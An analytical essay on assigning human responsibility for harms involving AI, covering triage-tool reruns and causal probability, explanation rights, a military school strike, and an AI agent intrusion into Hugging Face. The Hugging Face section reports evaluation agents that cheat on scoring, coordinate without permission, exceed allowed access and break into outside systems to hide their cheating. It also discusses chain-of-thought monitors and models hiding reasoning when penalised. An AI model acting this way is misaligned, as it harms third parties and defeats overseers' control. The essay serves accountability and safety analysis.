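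How a model is tested can change its answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues required the tool to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own asthma emergency scenario and varied only the form of the answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 4 runs to 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 runs with either format.

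When the same team gave six models the original emergency cases, the result was the opposite. The models underrated the urgency of 17% of the cases in the original letter format and 50% in free text. Part of that gap came from the scoring, because every free-text "error" was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours". These results don't show that either format is generally safer. An expert who reruns the clinic's case has to copy the format, instructions and scoring that the clinic used, or the test will measure something else.

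### How 40 errors and 10 errors become 75%

Suppose that the triage tool's output varies from run to run and that the tool has two modes. In full mode, which the manual requires, it writes out an assessment before rating the case. In quick mode, which the clinic had switched on, it gives the rating immediately. An expert obtains the version that was running on the day and the exact text that the receptionist entered, and runs the case 1,000 times in each mode. The figures are invented for illustration:

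| Mode | Runs | Low-urgency ratings (errors) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, as deployed | 1,000 | 40 | p1 = 4% |
| Full, as the manual required | 1,000 | 10 | p0 = 1% |

If the clinic had followed the manual, about 10 runs in every 1,000 would still have gone wrong. So at most 10 of the 40 errors in quick mode can be errors that would have happened anyway. The other 30 happened because of the setting:

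Share of errors due to the setting = (p1 − p0) / p1 = (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 75%

Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning more than 50% probable. On these figures, the patient would more likely than not have received a higher rating in full mode.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, derive the same formula for medical and environmental cases, where it is usually written with the relative risk, RR = p1 / p0:

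1 − 1/RR ≤ probability of causation ≤ 1

The upper limit can be below 100% in other cases, but not with error rates this small. Here RR is 4, so the probability lies between 75% and 100%. It could exceed 75% because some runs that fail in full mode might have succeeded in quick mode. If no run would fail in both modes, the setting would account for all 40 errors.

The probability exceeds 50% whenever RR is above 2, but a lower RR does not rule out causation. With 15 errors against 10, RR is 1.5 and the probability is at least 33%. It might still exceed 50%, but the reruns alone could not show whether it does.

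The 75% figure is also not the clinic's share of the blame. Dawid and colleagues stress that an outcome can have several causes, so the probabilities for those causes may add up to more than 100%. Suppose the receptionist had also failed to enter that the patient was sweating, and adding this fact removed 80% of the errors. Both findings could be correct, since either change might have been enough to prevent the same error.

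The 75% also applies only to the rating, whereas the patient has to show that she would have escaped the injury, unless a court accepts a less demanding test such as English law's "material contribution". If a higher rating would have given her an 80% chance of treatment in time to save her heart, the combined probability is at least 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. If her chance of timely treatment was only 60%, that minimum falls to 45%, and the reruns no longer show that the wrong setting probably caused the damage.

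### When the calculation fails

The two thousand runs contain only 50 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the 75% runs from about 50% to 87%, and the result only just clears the legal threshold. With 100 runs in each mode and the same error rates, there would be 4 errors against 1, and the expert could not rule out that the setting made no difference. With 10,000 runs in each mode, the interval would narrow to about 69% to 80%. Software is usually cheap to rerun, so an expert has little excuse for doing too few runs.

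The problem is harder if the developer has retired the model, because the expert may be able to test only its successor, which could have a very different error rate. Error rates differ between current models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of its responses to high-risk cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

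The data may have changed too. If the tool uses the patient's medical record, a rerun after the event will include the heart attack, and the rating will probably be high in both modes. The expert needs the record as it stood when the patient arrived.

Dawid and colleagues also assume no confounding, which here means that nothing else about the case was associated with the choice of mode. This assumption would fail if the clinic used quick mode only on busy days, when receptionists also typed shorter notes. The expert can avoid this problem by rerunning the exact entry in both modes. If the entry is lost and the expert has to write a plausible one, the comparison may not apply to the patient's case.

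Even a perfect comparison gives only a rate, but the court has to decide about one event. Chesterman notes that the law calls for an individual assessment of each case, not a forecast from a larger set. This objection is weaker here than in a drug trial, because the 2,000 runs all use this patient's data instead of other people's. But it still applies, because the rates don't show whether her low rating was one of the 30 errors that the setting caused or one of the 10 that might have happened regardless.

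Software sometimes offers a way around this that medicine does not, since a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. If the log includes the random seed, the expert may be able to reproduce the original rating exactly and then replay the run with only the mode changed. A higher rating in the replay would be direct evidence about the event itself, but not conclusive evidence, because changing the mode can also change how the software uses the same random numbers.

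### What an explanation from the model can prove

A language model readily generates reasons for its output. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded from ChatGPT Health's explanations that it had underestimated an asthma attack because it recognised a warning sign and then rationalised it away. Its output mentioned the patient's raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but also described the patient as "still speaking in full sentences".

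The results of Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest another possible cause, the answer format, which is missing from those explanations. For three of the five models in their asthma experiment, the requirement to answer with a letter accounted for most of the difference. They did not test ChatGPT Health or use the original asthma case, so they haven't shown that the first interpretation was wrong. But the explanations could sound equally convincing whether or not the format was responsible, and only a rerun in the same product could show whether it was.

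Ezell and colleagues see more value in the chain of thought, the text that some models write while working towards an answer. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. Such text at least dates from the event, whereas an explanation requested a week later is new output. But it does not always reflect the process that produced the answer. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. A written plan to skip tests is therefore strong evidence when a log shows that tests were skipped, but the absence of a plan proves little.

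Separate software can offer another kind of explanation by ranking the inputs by their influence. Bathaee warned that these rankings also have limits. An input that ranks fourth on average may decide one case and be irrelevant in the next, depending on the other inputs.

Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal workings. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe related work on three small models whose internal settings are public. Features associated with medical content were active while the models processed the patient's story in either format, but inactive at the point where the models chose a letter. This begins to explain why the format matters. However, this kind of analysis requires access that an outside investigator rarely has, and the findings may not apply to a larger commercial model.

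An explanation is most useful as a hypothesis to test. If the triage tool's explanation is that normal blood pressure lowered the rating, the expert can enter a different blood pressure and run the case again. If the rating stays the same, blood pressure was probably not the reason.

### The duty to explain and the evidence

Someone has to commission these tests, and Jankov and Piernot observe that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the necessary evidence. The clinic owes the patient an explanation, but the developer has the old version of the tool and the change log. A 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limits how far a company can use complexity or secrecy as a reason not to explain.

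In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and cited trade secrecy to withhold more.

The CJEU held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The duty to explain applies even when the system is complex. If a company says the information contains trade secrets, it must hand the material to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how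 much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision had done.

The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed her result. A company can work this out by rerunning the assessment, even if nobody can interpret the model. But such an answer covers only the person's data. The clinic's patient might learn that chest pain would have raised her rating and never find out that the tool was in the wrong mode.

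It is also unclear whether she could use this right, even in an EU country. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, but a nurse signed her recommendation. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in an earlier case about a credit agency, SCHUFA, that the score itself is the decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue that a nurse with twenty seconds per case draws strongly on the rating. But the SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts, and a court might see a clinical check differently.

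Such an explanation also would not include the developer's test results or the complaints from other clinics, which she would probably need for a negligence claim. She would have to rely on a court's power to order disclosure to get them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive supplements that power with presumptions in the claimant's favour.

Legal proceedings can also last longer than the evidence is kept. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its assessment adequately. The decision became final, but the authority responsible for enforcing it refused to act, and the CJEU's answer came more than five years after the Austrian ruling. If the clinic's patient had to wait that long, logs that the developer kept for 30 days would have been deleted years earlier.

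## Tracing the human decisions that led to the error

Suppose the patient's lawyer gets the logs before anyone deletes them, and an expert's reruns show that quick mode probably caused the low rating. The lawyer asks who switched that mode on. The clinic's manager thinks the developer's engineer did it during installation. The engineer remembers a request from the front desk, where the staff assumed the AI picked its own mode. The developer's managers point out that every triage tool misses some heart attacks and that, under the licence, the clinic uses the tool at its own risk.

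All these people may be telling the truth as they know it, yet nobody seems responsible for a decision that harmed someone. Negligence can go unnoticed this way without any cover-up. Helen Nissenbaum described the process in 1996, when programmers still wrote most software rule by rule. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends the argument to machine learning.

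### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. Anything that hides the cause or the fault makes people less likely to answer for the harm. Nissenbaum called such obstacles barriers to accountability and named four: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability.

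The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to a computer system that the event closest to the harm may be far from the decision behind it. The phrase comes from the political scientist Dennis Thompson. Within a company, no single person makes all the development decisions. Separate teams write different parts and borrow other people's software, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail too. *A Tech Blame Game*, an essay from the New England Board of Higher Education, warns that searching for a single culprit can obscure serious faults in a system and make one person a scapegoat.

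Treating bugs as inevitable, or as "natural hazards of any substantial system", makes it harder to assign responsibility, because nobody is at fault for an error that nobody could have prevented. But what counts as inevitable changes over time. Once a new testing tool can catch a certain kind of error, leaving that error in a product starts to look careless.

The computer becomes a scapegoat when people find one explanation for an injury and stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet helps cause the injury but has no intentions. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" for a related habit of speaking about a product as if it made moral choices, which seems to shift responsibility from its makers to the product. The Stanford leaders who attributed their vaccine list to "very complex algorithms" did something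 similar. Cooper and colleagues note that injured people sometimes blame the system because they cannot find out whom else to blame, so scapegoating isn't always a tactic.

Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming liability for what it does, usually in terms that customers accept with a click. Unlike the other barriers, this one can remain even when everyone knows who made the mistake, because the contract means that they do not have to answer for it. Cooper and colleagues add that companies cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that some manufacturers shift blame to users.

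### What machine learning adds

More people contribute to a learned model than to a conventional program. Some define the task and choose the data, others select a type of model and train many versions of it, someone picks the "best" version by a chosen measure, and others monitor it after release. If the firm builds on another company's model, many people also contributed to that model. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through this process as "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier".

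The claim that errors are inevitable also becomes more plausible, because a statistical model always makes some. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94% accurate, so it should be wrong about 60 times among 1,000 patients. If it is wrong 60 times, the developer can tell each injured patient that the system performed as promised. If it is wrong 90 times, the developer can call the extra 30 errors a bug, so nobody has to answer for the errors in either case.

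Somebody decided that 94% accuracy was good enough for release. Somebody also chose to measure overall accuracy, which counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Those decisions were avoidable, even though an individual error may be unavoidable once they are in place.

People can also blame mathematics for an error. After journalists reported racial bias in Northpointe's program for assessing the risk of reoffending, the company replied that different definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one under which its program showed no bias. Such definitions can conflict, which makes it more important to know who chose between them. People can blame randomness too. Changing just the order of the training examples can alter how well a tumour-detection model performs, so a bad result may look like bad luck, but the developers still decided how many versions to train and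 compare before releasing one.

Cooper and colleagues do not measure how often any of this happens, but they offer evidence that the barriers can weaken. Many computer scientists traced discrimination by algorithms to unbalanced training data and designed methods to correct for it, rather than dismissing it as a bug or a natural property of machine learning. This was progress, although "biased data" can also become a scapegoat if nobody asks who selected the data.

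### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported more than 150 deaths, and *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165. A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that at least 175 people were killed, including about 120 children. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives a toll of at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab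 Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Many people immediately suspected AI. American forces were planning strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, can suggest targets and was running Anthropic's Claude. But on March 11 The New York Times (2026) reported that officials saw the strike as a common, if sometimes devastating, "human error in wartime". A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the site was probably a "deliberate" target, from a list that people had compiled over decades. That would support the officials' view, because finding the site would not have required an AI system.

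The reported failures go back years. The school was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, satellite images from 2013 show a single site, while images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

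The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the fence had already been visible for about three years. If both reports are right, the age of the imagery cannot fully explain the error, because even images that old should have shown that the site had changed.

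In documentary testimony reported by Woodcock and Dorsey, a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) describes a wider problem of overdue target reviews. Internal rules required staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years. Analysts routinely warned senior personnel that records had gone unreviewed for longer, and the leadership regarded this as acceptable. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, "human error in wartime" is a misleading description. Like "bug" in software, the phrase suggests a slip anyone could make, when in fact managers decided in peacetime to accept a backlog they knew about.

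The military may have had a later chance to catch the mistake through target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone started it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting jobs.

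### Why "humans, not AI" is also incomplete

Woodcock and Dorsey think it is too narrow to ask whether an AI system mistook the school for a military site. In their view, AI helped turn faulty intelligence into a strike faster and left people less time to check it, whether or not AI created that intelligence. International humanitarian law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to meet that standard. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if very high speed becomes normal, commanders and lawyers will come to regard less checking as all that is "feasible".

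Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes one person half an hour. The checks would then take 2,500 hours of work, or about 26 people on duty at all times for four days. That seems possible for a large military. At the 1,000 targets an hour that the US Department of Defense reportedly hopes to generate in future, checking would take 500 people at a time. A fast system therefore doesn't by itself rule out verification, but commanders do when they raise the number of targets without providing enough people to check them.

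However, speed probably does not fully explain the failure in Minab. Several reviews had missed the school in peacetime. Albergotti notes that reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare new satellite photos with old ones, would have had little reason to doubt the target. More time would have helped only if they had used it to check other sources. An internet search could have been enough to find the school, since even Iranian business listings included it.

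How the military chose to use AI also matters. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says the targeting systems serve primarily to generate as many potential high-value military targets as possible. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could instead compare the database with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), platforms like Maven already let planners choose which data to use and include functions that flag how recent the data is. If Maven did use the old entry, an investigator should ask who configured those functions.

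The AI's role in the strike is still unresolved. The Asser Institute concluded in March that AI was unlikely to be the main cause, but EconoTimes cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only the AI in its headline, but describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly found three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. He may be right, but that would account for only the last in a long series of decisions.

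The Pentagon has published very little. KEYT, a California television station, reported in July that officials had confirmed that they had assigned an investigation to a general from outside Central Command, the command responsible for the war. They have not named the general. According to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has kept it since. In their letter, the senators demanded the complete investigation without redactions, but EconoTimes reported on October 23 that it was still unpublished. Almost everything known about the 2019 note, the vetting and Maven's role therefore comes from journalists and their sources, many of them unnamed. This lack of published information is not due to any model's opacity, since the records exist and the organisation under investigation has them.

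### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI has disclosed much more about the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, but the first accounts left people out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a BBC headline that began "OpenAI says its AI went rogue", which suggests that the AI acted alone. The first statement from OpenAI (2026) was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which describes the two companies cooperating without indicating who caused the incident.

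As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the models' goal came from OpenAI, which had set them the task of hacking in a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI gives a reasonable justification for switching off some of the models' safeguards. It needs to know a model's full abilities to decide what protections to add before release, and a model that refuses to try would reveal little about those abilities.

That justification does not extend to every safeguard. OpenAI already used software to monitor the models' chains of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. A monitor that only reads what a model writes would not have lowered the model's score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The system OpenAI had in July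 might have been slower, since the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

OpenAI also reran the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. With these protections, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If the relative risk (RR) without them is 100 or more, the formula for reruns, 1 − 1/RR, implies that at least 99% of such break-ins would be attributable to their absence. But OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and "can drop over 100x" may describe the best case.

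The choice of tasks mattered too. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI also let some agents use far more computation than its products allow, and the agents that worked longest were more likely to join the discussion. People had set tasks that might have no legitimate solution, given the agents a very long time to work on them and provided no safe way to give up.

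### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. The dates below come from the company's technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents getting internet access against the rules |
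| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | The hacking tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| July 19–20 | A further alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

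Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, without knowing that its own models were responsible.

The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although a team had seen it in May and responders had identified it again on June 27. The analyst's note about Minab similarly failed to reach the commanders. In both cases, somebody noticed the problem and recorded it where the next decision-maker did not see it.

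OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its blog post of the same day used "should have". The difference matters because Feinberg's account of blame requires both causation and fault. "Could have" is about causation, whereas "should have" comes close to admitting fault.

Judging the on-call staff by the outcome alone would be unfair. They were looking at a test whose purpose was hacking, so signs of hacking may have seemed normal. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The June decision seems to have rested on the opposite default. The new rules should also make such decisions easier to judge later.

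### When alignment fails as well as security

Human decisions do not explain everything. OpenAI concluded that its models were also misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what the company intended. It found that they cheated to get good scores, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. "Gone rogue" is right in one respect, since nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. Some agents declined to take part, which suggests that the setup alone did not determine what each agent would do.

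Investigators can trace how a model became misaligned. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. People designed the tasks and the scoring, and decided how closely to watch the results. OpenAI did not intend to reward cheating, and it writes that the scale of its training makes such faults hard to eliminate. However, it had known for a decade that models find unintended ways to earn rewards.

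Independent researchers have examined only part of this history. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the events of July 7 to 13. They identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack, and found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could disguise their cheating. These findings explain a good deal about the models, but the study period starts on the day the tests resumed. It excludes the May sighting, the June 27 decision and the July 5 response, so the public account of those events is OpenAI's own. The company has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

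State officials may learn more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents.

### A checklist of decisions

The two cases have little in common technically, but the same kinds of human decision matter in both. These decisions tend to leave a record, no matter how opaque the model is.

| Decision | What to ask | Where to find a record |
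|---|---|---|
| Data upkeep | When did someone last check this information, and who knew it was out of date? | Edit histories, review schedules, notes in other databases |
| Choice of task | Who set the goal, and could the system reach it legitimately? | Instructions, test specifications, earlier success rates |
| Permissions | Who decided what the system could access and which safeguards to switch off? | Access settings, configuration files, approvals |
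| Testing | Which failures did anyone look for before relying on the system? | Test plans, results, release decisions |
| Staffing | How many people had to check how many outputs? | Rotas, budgets, unfilled posts |
| Response to warnings | Who saw the warning, what did they decide and whom did they tell? | Alerts, support tickets, on-call notes, messages |
| Pressure for speed | Who set the pace, and which check became shorter as a result? | Deadlines, output targets, times of approvals |

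Pressure for speed is probably the hardest to document, because managers rarely order anyone to skip a check. Investigators usually have to infer it from records of how many outputs there were and how many people were on duty. Lapses in data upkeep are easier to document than they look, because a missing record can be evidence. If the rules require a review every five years and the file shows none for ten, the investigator knows that someone missed at least one and can ask who was in charge at the time.

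Investigators need to handle warnings most carefully, because a single ignored alert looks damning once the harm has happened. They should collect the other alerts from the same period for comparison. If staff had already investigated fifty similar alerts and found them all harmless, it may have been reasonable to dismiss the next. Dismissing it would be harder to defend if there had been only two others and both were serious. The period examined should start well before the first known warning.

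In the clinic, most of this might take an afternoon. The tool's settings history shows when someone chose quick mode and from which account. The rota shows who was working, and the times of the nurse's signatures show how long each patient got. If these records show that the manager switched to quick mode in January, after two of the clinic's four nurses had left, and kept the same number of appointments, then the manager has a decision to explain. So does anyone who refused to pay for replacements. The patient's file names only the nurse, so the records are needed to identify these other people, who may not have been at the clinic on the day she came in.

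## Judging the person who was supposed to supervise the AI

Whatever the managers and engineers decided, the nurse signed the recommendation, and the patient went home because of it. An investigator can wrongly excuse him because "the AI erred", although catching its errors was his job, or wrongly blame him for missing an error that nobody in his position could realistically have caught.

### The moral crumple zone

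The second mistake is blaming a person for the failure of a largely automated system over which they had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to reduce the force on the driver. But the person who takes the blame protects the system and the people who built and run it. Elish stresses that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

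One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Workers were also unclogging a pipe when the accident began. That pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

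A person in a moral crumple zone gets more blame than their control over the outcome justifies. They may still have done something wrong, as the operators did in making the accident worse. To apply the idea fairly, an investigator needs a way to judge how much control the person had.

### Five conditions for a real check

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, argue that accountability has to rest with someone who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. In practice, an investigator can look for five things:

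| Condition | What to ask | The clinic's nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Could the supervisor see the facts that would expose the error? | The screen shows only the rating. He has to open the record to see the symptoms and blood pressure |
| Time | Was there enough time for every check the job required? | He gets 240 recommendations per shift, and a proper check takes four minutes |
| Competence | Did the supervisor know the work and the system's weaknesses? | He can recognise a heart attack, but nobody has told him which cases the tool gets wrong |
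| Authority | Could the supervisor overrule the system without being punished for it? | He can change a rating, but the manager questions nurses who do so often |
| Feedback | Did the supervisor find out about past errors? | He never hears what happened to the patients he sent home |

A supervisor who had all five and still missed an obvious error has little excuse. If one was missing, the investigator has to find out who was responsible for its absence and whether that absence explains why the supervisor missed the error. For example, a nurse who spent the shift watching videos cannot blame his workload for the miss.

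A lack of feedback is rarely a complete excuse, because a person can usually check one record properly without knowing how the last hundred turned out. But the lack of feedback makes carelessness more likely over time. If the nurse never learns of an error, each record she signs seems like further evidence that the tool is reliable.

### Sixteen hours of checks in an eight-hour shift

The nurse's biggest problem is time. With the illustrative figures in the table, the checks for one shift would take:

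240 recommendations × 4 minutes = 960 minutes = 16 hours

If the nurse spent his whole eight-hour shift on checks, he would have two minutes per patient. If his other work left him 80 minutes for checks, he would have 20 seconds per patient.

The nurse was not negligent merely because he didn't check every record fully, since no reasonable nurse could have. The clinic is more likely to have been negligent, because its manager set the number of appointments and the staffing. The manager could have discovered the problem by timing the checks and looking at the appointment book. As with the targets in Iran, the fault lies in setting a pace without providing enough people to check the results.

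The clinic could also have reduced the risk cheaply by having a nurse check just the low-urgency ratings, the only ones that send a patient home. If 90 of the 240 ratings were low, a nurse with no other duties could check them all in six hours, and this patient's record would have been among them. Some errors in the other 150 ratings would get through, but those patients would at least see a clinician.

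The developer may share the fault. If it advertised that one nurse could approve 30 patients an hour, it encouraged the workload that made checking impossible. It would also be at fault if it knew how customers were using the tool and still relied on the nurse's check as its main safeguard.

The nurse may be partly at fault too. By signing, he told everyone else that somebody had checked the record. If he knew that this was untrue and told nobody, he helped to hide the problem, although an employee who fears for his job has less choice than his manager. He is also responsible for what he could have done in the time he had. If the patient was standing in front of him, sweating and grey, he didn't need four minutes to notice that something was wrong. If he had warned the manager in writing that he couldn't keep up, most of the blame would move to the manager.

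### Why more time may not be enough

Even with sixteen hours, the nurse might miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In the experiment reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, six radiologists looked for signs of lung cancer in 90 chest X-rays, first without AI and later with results that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Where the supposed AI missed a cancer, the radiologists missed it in up to 33.0% of readings, compared with 2.7% when they read the same X-rays without AI.

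The AI's false alarms also influenced the radiologists. Without AI, they wrongly asked for a follow-up in 51.4% of these cases. The share rose to 80.5% when they believed the AI's result would be deleted, and to 86.0% when they believed it would stay in the patient's file. This suggests some of them were thinking about how a disagreement would look later. But the study was small, all the radiologists worked at one site, the X-rays contained more disease than usual, and no real patient depended on the answers.

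Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a good nurse will notice when an AI's rating is wrong.

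### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

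Vasquez met four of the five conditions. She had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Her three weeks of training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and she had completed the route 73 times. She could take control at any time. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, which is short but not instant.

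Video shows that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break, and records show that her phone was streaming a television show the whole time. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. She was not watching the road in either case, but if her lawyers are right, her employer's own software was part of the distraction.

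Uber did not meet the feedback condition. It had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber had reason to look, because it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

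The company had also removed several protections:

- About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one.
- It switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the standard system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.
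- Its own software delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not use it to soften the impact.

Uber was therefore relying on one person to stay alert behind a system that usually worked. Research reviewed by the NTSB shows that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. The agency called this automation complacency and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". Uber could have planned for this problem. When it resumed testing nine months later, each car had two people, a camera that chimed when the driver looked away, and Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on.

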